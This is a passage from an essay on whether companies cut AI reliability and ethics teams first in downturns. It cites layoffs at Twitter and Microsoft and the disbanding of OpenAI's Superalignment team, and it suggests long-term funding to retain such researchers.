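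The opposing view is that companies would cut reliability teams first, because the savings appear sooner than the damage. Lockheed's abandoned tool fits this view, although technical problems contributed to its failure. The technology downturn of 2022–23 gives more direct evidence. Twitter laid off most of its algorithmic ethics and accountability team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts and while it was increasing its investment in OpenAI. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules, but lost people who helped product teams apply them.

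These teams did more than reliability research, and both companies also laid off thousands of other people. Nobody has published the comparison needed to show that reliability teams are cut first, which would set dismissal rates for reliability researchers against those for engineers of similar seniority. Such teams can also be cut during a boom. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its compute and was then disbanded during a period of heavy investment.

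Both predictions could come true for different kinds of work. A company short of cash would keep the people who stop its AI agent from issuing false refunds, but could dismiss those studying how a model represents uncertainty. Some of those researchers might find jobs at universities or government institutes, if those employers had money at the time. A funder that wanted to keep them in the field could set aside cash or government bonds while AI share prices were still high, and promise grants that run for five years or more.
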